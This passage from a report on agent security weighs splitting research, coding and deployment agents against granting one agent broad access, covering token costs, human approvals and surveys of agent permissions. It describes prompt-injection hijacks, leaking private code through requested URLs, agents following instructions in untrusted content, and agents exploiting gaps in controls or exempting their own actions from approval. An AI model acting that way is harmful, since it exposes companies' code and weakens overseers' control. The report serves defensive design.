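A company can learn more by running the permission system on real tasks in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, where the system records what it would have blocked but leaves the agent's existing access unchanged. Staff could then compare the predicted permissions with the ones the agent used to estimate how many honest tasks the system would have interrupted. That estimate would probably be too high, because agents also use tools they don't need, like the shell in Luo and colleagues' example.

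## What does separation cost, and who practises it?

Limiting what an agent can access has little downside when the agent needs nothing more to finish its part of a job. In June 2025 Willison asked Codex to fix the link previews for his blog and left the agent's internet access off. A setup script had already installed the database and packages the blog needed, and the repository contained all the information the task required, so Codex did not need to go online. In just over four minutes, it edited two page templates and added a test, which passed.

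Collecting public advisories is easy to separate, because the research agent needs only a package name and returns a short answer. Releasing a tested version is also easy to separate. Separation is hard when each web search depends on details of the private code and on the previous answer, as is often the case in debugging.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on performance. Several agents work well for research because they can search in parallel. They work less well for most coding because its parts depend on one another and the agents need to share the same context. Newer models are probably better at coordinating, but they still can't use code the company has withheld from them.

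Anthropic also found that vague instructions lead to wasted work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Separating agents for security makes such instructions harder to write, because the details that would make a question precise are often private.

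### When the new library breaks the build

If the coding agent installs version 4.4 of the library and the build fails with an unfamiliar error, somebody has to look up the error online.

An agent with access to everything can search for the error, read a forum thread, change the code and build again. If the first answer is wrong, it can search again immediately. With the three separated agents, the job goes like this:

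1. The research agent's record of the fixed version passes through the checking program to the coding agent. Staff review the new version before it enters the internal mirror.
2. The build fails, and the coding agent writes a question. A person removes any private details and sends it to the research agent.
3. The research agent reports what it found. A person reads the report and tells the coding agent, in their own words, what to try.
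4. The build succeeds, and the coding agent opens a pull request. After a person reviews it, the tested version goes to the deployment agent.

That makes four handoffs and four reviews. Each further question adds two of each, so a job with q questions needs 2 + 2q handoffs and as many reviews, or eight of each for three questions. If a review takes 20 minutes, including the wait for someone to start it, eight reviews take 2 hours and 40 minutes, during which the live service remains vulnerable.

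A third arrangement lets the coding agent read a few documentation sites itself. The table compares all three arrangements. The counts apply when a person always reviews the code changes and the single agent downloads the library from a public registry without a separate review.

| | One agent with everything | Separated agents | Coding agent with a few documentation sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0 handoffs, 1 review | 4 handoffs, 4 reviews | 2 handoffs, 2 reviews |
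| Three questions | 0 handoffs, 1 review | 8 handoffs, 8 reviews | 2 handoffs, 2 reviews, if the sites have the answers |
| What it can look up | Anything public | Anything public, but without showing the code to the research agent | Only what those sites publish |
| Worst likely result of a hijack | Stolen code and control of the live service | A misleading report, or bad code that reaches review | Leaked code, or bad code that reaches review |

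Access to the documentation sites saves a lot of time, but it reintroduces a weaker version of the lethal trifecta. The agent has private code, reads text written by outsiders, and can send out pieces of the code in the URLs it requests. The company should choose sites where only the library's maintainers can publish, which rules out the user forum and most of GitHub.

Storing a copy of the documentation next to the package in the internal mirror would be safer still, because the agent could read it without contacting any outside site. A stored copy won't explain every odd build failure, so the research agent would still have to handle some questions. For simple ones, a fixed form with the library, version and function name could replace reviewing the question and reading a full report.

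### Tokens and time

Model providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In Anthropic's data from 2025, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats, or nearly 4 times as many as single agents.

That ratio is a poor estimate of how many extra tokens separation requires, because Anthropic's system deliberately used more tokens to run subagents that searched in parallel. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The running example needs only one research agent.

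*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple cost model that fits the example better. For a chain of agents,

total tokens ≈ (L + 1)x + 2mL

where L is the number of handoffs, x is the number of tokens each agent uses for its own work, and m is the length of each message. The messages count twice because one agent writes them and the next reads them. With four handoffs, 20,000 tokens of work per agent and 50-token records, the total is 100,400 tokens, of which the messages account for only 400. Even 2,000-token reports would add only 16,000. The larger expense is running a model again after each handoff, though a single agent would have to do some of the same work.

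Long conversations between agents are more wasteful. *PACE* (2026) estimates how many tokens remain for each call to a model when a group of agents shares a fixed budget:

tokens per call = (budget − overhead) ÷ (agents × rounds)

Overhead includes the agents' instructions and any earlier messages they have to reread. If the budget is 100,000 tokens and the overhead is 5,000 per agent, a single agent making one call has 95,000 tokens for reasoning, while three agents talking for two rounds have about 14,200 per call. Most of that drop comes from dividing the budget among six calls, but overhead also grows as the agents repeat their conversation to one another. A three-field record avoids this repetition because the coding agent never receives the research agent's conversation.

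Dividing a fixed token budget among agents can also make the answers slightly worse. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 55.1% correctly and a sequence of agents 50.7%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 54.7% and 51.6%. The margins of error overlap at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. The model's reported token counts were also unreliable, so the two systems may not have used equal numbers of thinking tokens.

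Using multiple agents may add delay more consistently than it adds tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centrally coordinated group took 27.7, with the same average reasoning budget. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, mainly because an especially demanding kind of task went to single agents, but the multi-agent runs still took the longest.

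Two runs with similar token totals can also differ several-fold in price, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. An agent that starts with a fresh context may lose some of that discount. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes a team of agents that used about 113 million tokens in 110 minutes to build software from scratch. The first round alone cost $418 at list prices.

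### Approvals and blind spots

People's attention is probably the scarcest resource in the separated design. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Their declining attention, which Anthropic noticed within weeks, is more worrying.

The sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, so a developer who used to see 100 a day would now see 16. Isolation reduced the work of supervision in this case because nobody has to approve a command that can't reach anything important. Separation adds to that work if a person must approve every handoff.

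Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that it has gone off track instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts that this will work as well when people supervise several agents at once.

*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a NIST post, compares frequent approval requests to the login prompts that people accept out of habit. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on a Japanese technology site, describes one alternative from the post. A person approves a "flight plan" in advance, and the system stops the agent if it deviates from the plan. This should work well for the deployment agent, whose steps rarely change, but a useful plan for an unfamiliar build error would be much harder to write.

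Isolation can also hide an agent from the company's security staff, as Claude Cowork's virtual machine does. Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for customers' questions about this. A company that discards its agents' machines after each task has to copy the logs out first.

When work is divided among several agents, each produces its own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that fragmented logs can make it hard to find out which agent caused an error. They recommend recording all exchanges between agents in one audit log and isolating agents so they can't write to the logs. In the running example, staff should be able to trace a faulty release back through the pull request to the original advisory.

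### The case for broad access

Anthropic says its developers are more productive now that they routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. As agents become able to do work that used to need a whole team, companies that refuse them access lose more of the work agents could do. Anthropic thinks this strongly favours using agents, provided that companies can limit the damage they could cause.

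Anthropic sells these agents, and its article includes no measurement of the claimed productivity gain, but the claim is plausible. In the running example, the agent with access to everything could repair the build while the separated agents waited for their second review. Whoever restricts an agent's access also has to anticipate what a job will need, and systems that set permissions automatically sometimes deny access to legitimate tasks.

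The same company also provides some of the best evidence for firm limits. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great, and it later cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet. In its article, the company recommends building hard boundaries first and relying on the model's behaviour second. It adds that a tight boundary lets people supervise the agent less, without approving each step.

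Anthropic's argument therefore supports giving an agent generous access inside a boundary much more than it supports giving one agent the internet, the source code and production credentials. A coding agent can have any build tool on a disposable machine. Broad access to internal services is riskier, but a company can usually restart a service that an agent has broken, whereas it can't take back stolen customer data.

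### What companies do in practice

Many companies give their agents more lasting access than they need. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in software development or engineering. 1Password sells software for managing credentials, so it benefits from results that make poor credential management look common and dangerous.

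In the survey, 71% of respondents said their company's agents could reach sensitive data, such as customer information and intellectual property. Such access can be necessary, since a coding agent has to read the source code. Persistent access, which continues after the task ends, is more worrying, and 40% of the developers gave it to agents. At 41% of the organisations, agents were reaching data without approval.

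Almost half the developers (47%) agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. This suggests that prompt injection is common outside laboratories, but the question covered everything from annoyances to serious thefts, and the developers may have misdiagnosed the cause. Among all respondents, 27% reported a security incident caused by "overprivileged non-human identities", a category that includes ordinary software accounts as well as agents.

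The developers seem aware of the problem. 65% said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. Among all respondents, 47% wanted credentials that expire after each task. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 1Password is building a service to issue credentials to agents, so the company also has a commercial interest in these findings.

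Other surveys, in which security companies also have an interest, give a similar picture. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders co-published by Cequence Security, only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*). In a survey of 306 security executives by Okta, which sells identity software, 21% relied on shared credentials or on accounts with broad permissions (SC Media, *Loss of control*).

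Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a third survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter counted defining what an agent may do among their two main controls, which put it last on the list. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, another security company, blames friction. He says organisations plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

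These figures don't show how many companies keep web research apart from source code. The number of agents a company runs doesn't show this either, because several agents can share the same access. In the survey that Cequence co-published, more than 43% of organisations were running between 6 and 20 agents, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. Anthropic's 2025 research system had many subagents, but it could search a user's private Google documents as well as the web. Anthropic divided the work to get better answers, not to keep private data away from text written by strangers.

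Some organisations review access before an agent starts work. Immuta, a data security company, checks its employees' agents before the employees can publish them and before it approves connections to other services. Its security chief, Michael Scott, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent should get only the permissions the task needs and lose them afterwards.

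### What governments and standards bodies recommend

Six national security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommend the kind of separation in the running example. They advise developers to use different agents for different functions and to control the handoffs strictly. They suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which resemble the research and deployment agents. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, for now, prioritise containing risk over efficiency. By that standard, the company should probably not let an agent release software to its live service.

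The agencies also want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as outgoing network connections. A more workable reading for the research agent is that a person should approve the list of sites it may open and any later additions, since having to approve every page would make the agent useless. The system's designers should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions.

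For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest asking several agents to agree. This uses more tokens and may add less protection than it seems to, because agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

The agencies' reading list includes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks. They also recommend using OWASP's work on generative AI in threat modelling, the process of working out in advance how an attacker might proceed. They caution that OWASP's separate list for language models focuses on weaknesses in the models, so it may miss attacks specific to agents.

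NIST is working on how to identify agents and control their access. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a temporary one for each task (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It received more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology can't yet fully meet every principle, and plans to publish a practical guide.

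NIST and two other US agencies also issued voluntary practices that month for organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists least-privilege access, single-use machines, and strict network allowlists behind a monitored gateway. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

US officials disagree about how much human supervision of AI agents is realistic. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contract support. MeriTalk reports that he would rather restrict the agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back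 to employees.

Rojas has the stronger case if "in the loop" means approving every step, because tired reviewers approve almost everything, but Phogat's is stronger for actions that are hard to undo. In the running example, a person could let the research agent read its permitted sites unsupervised and still decide whether version 4.4 goes live.
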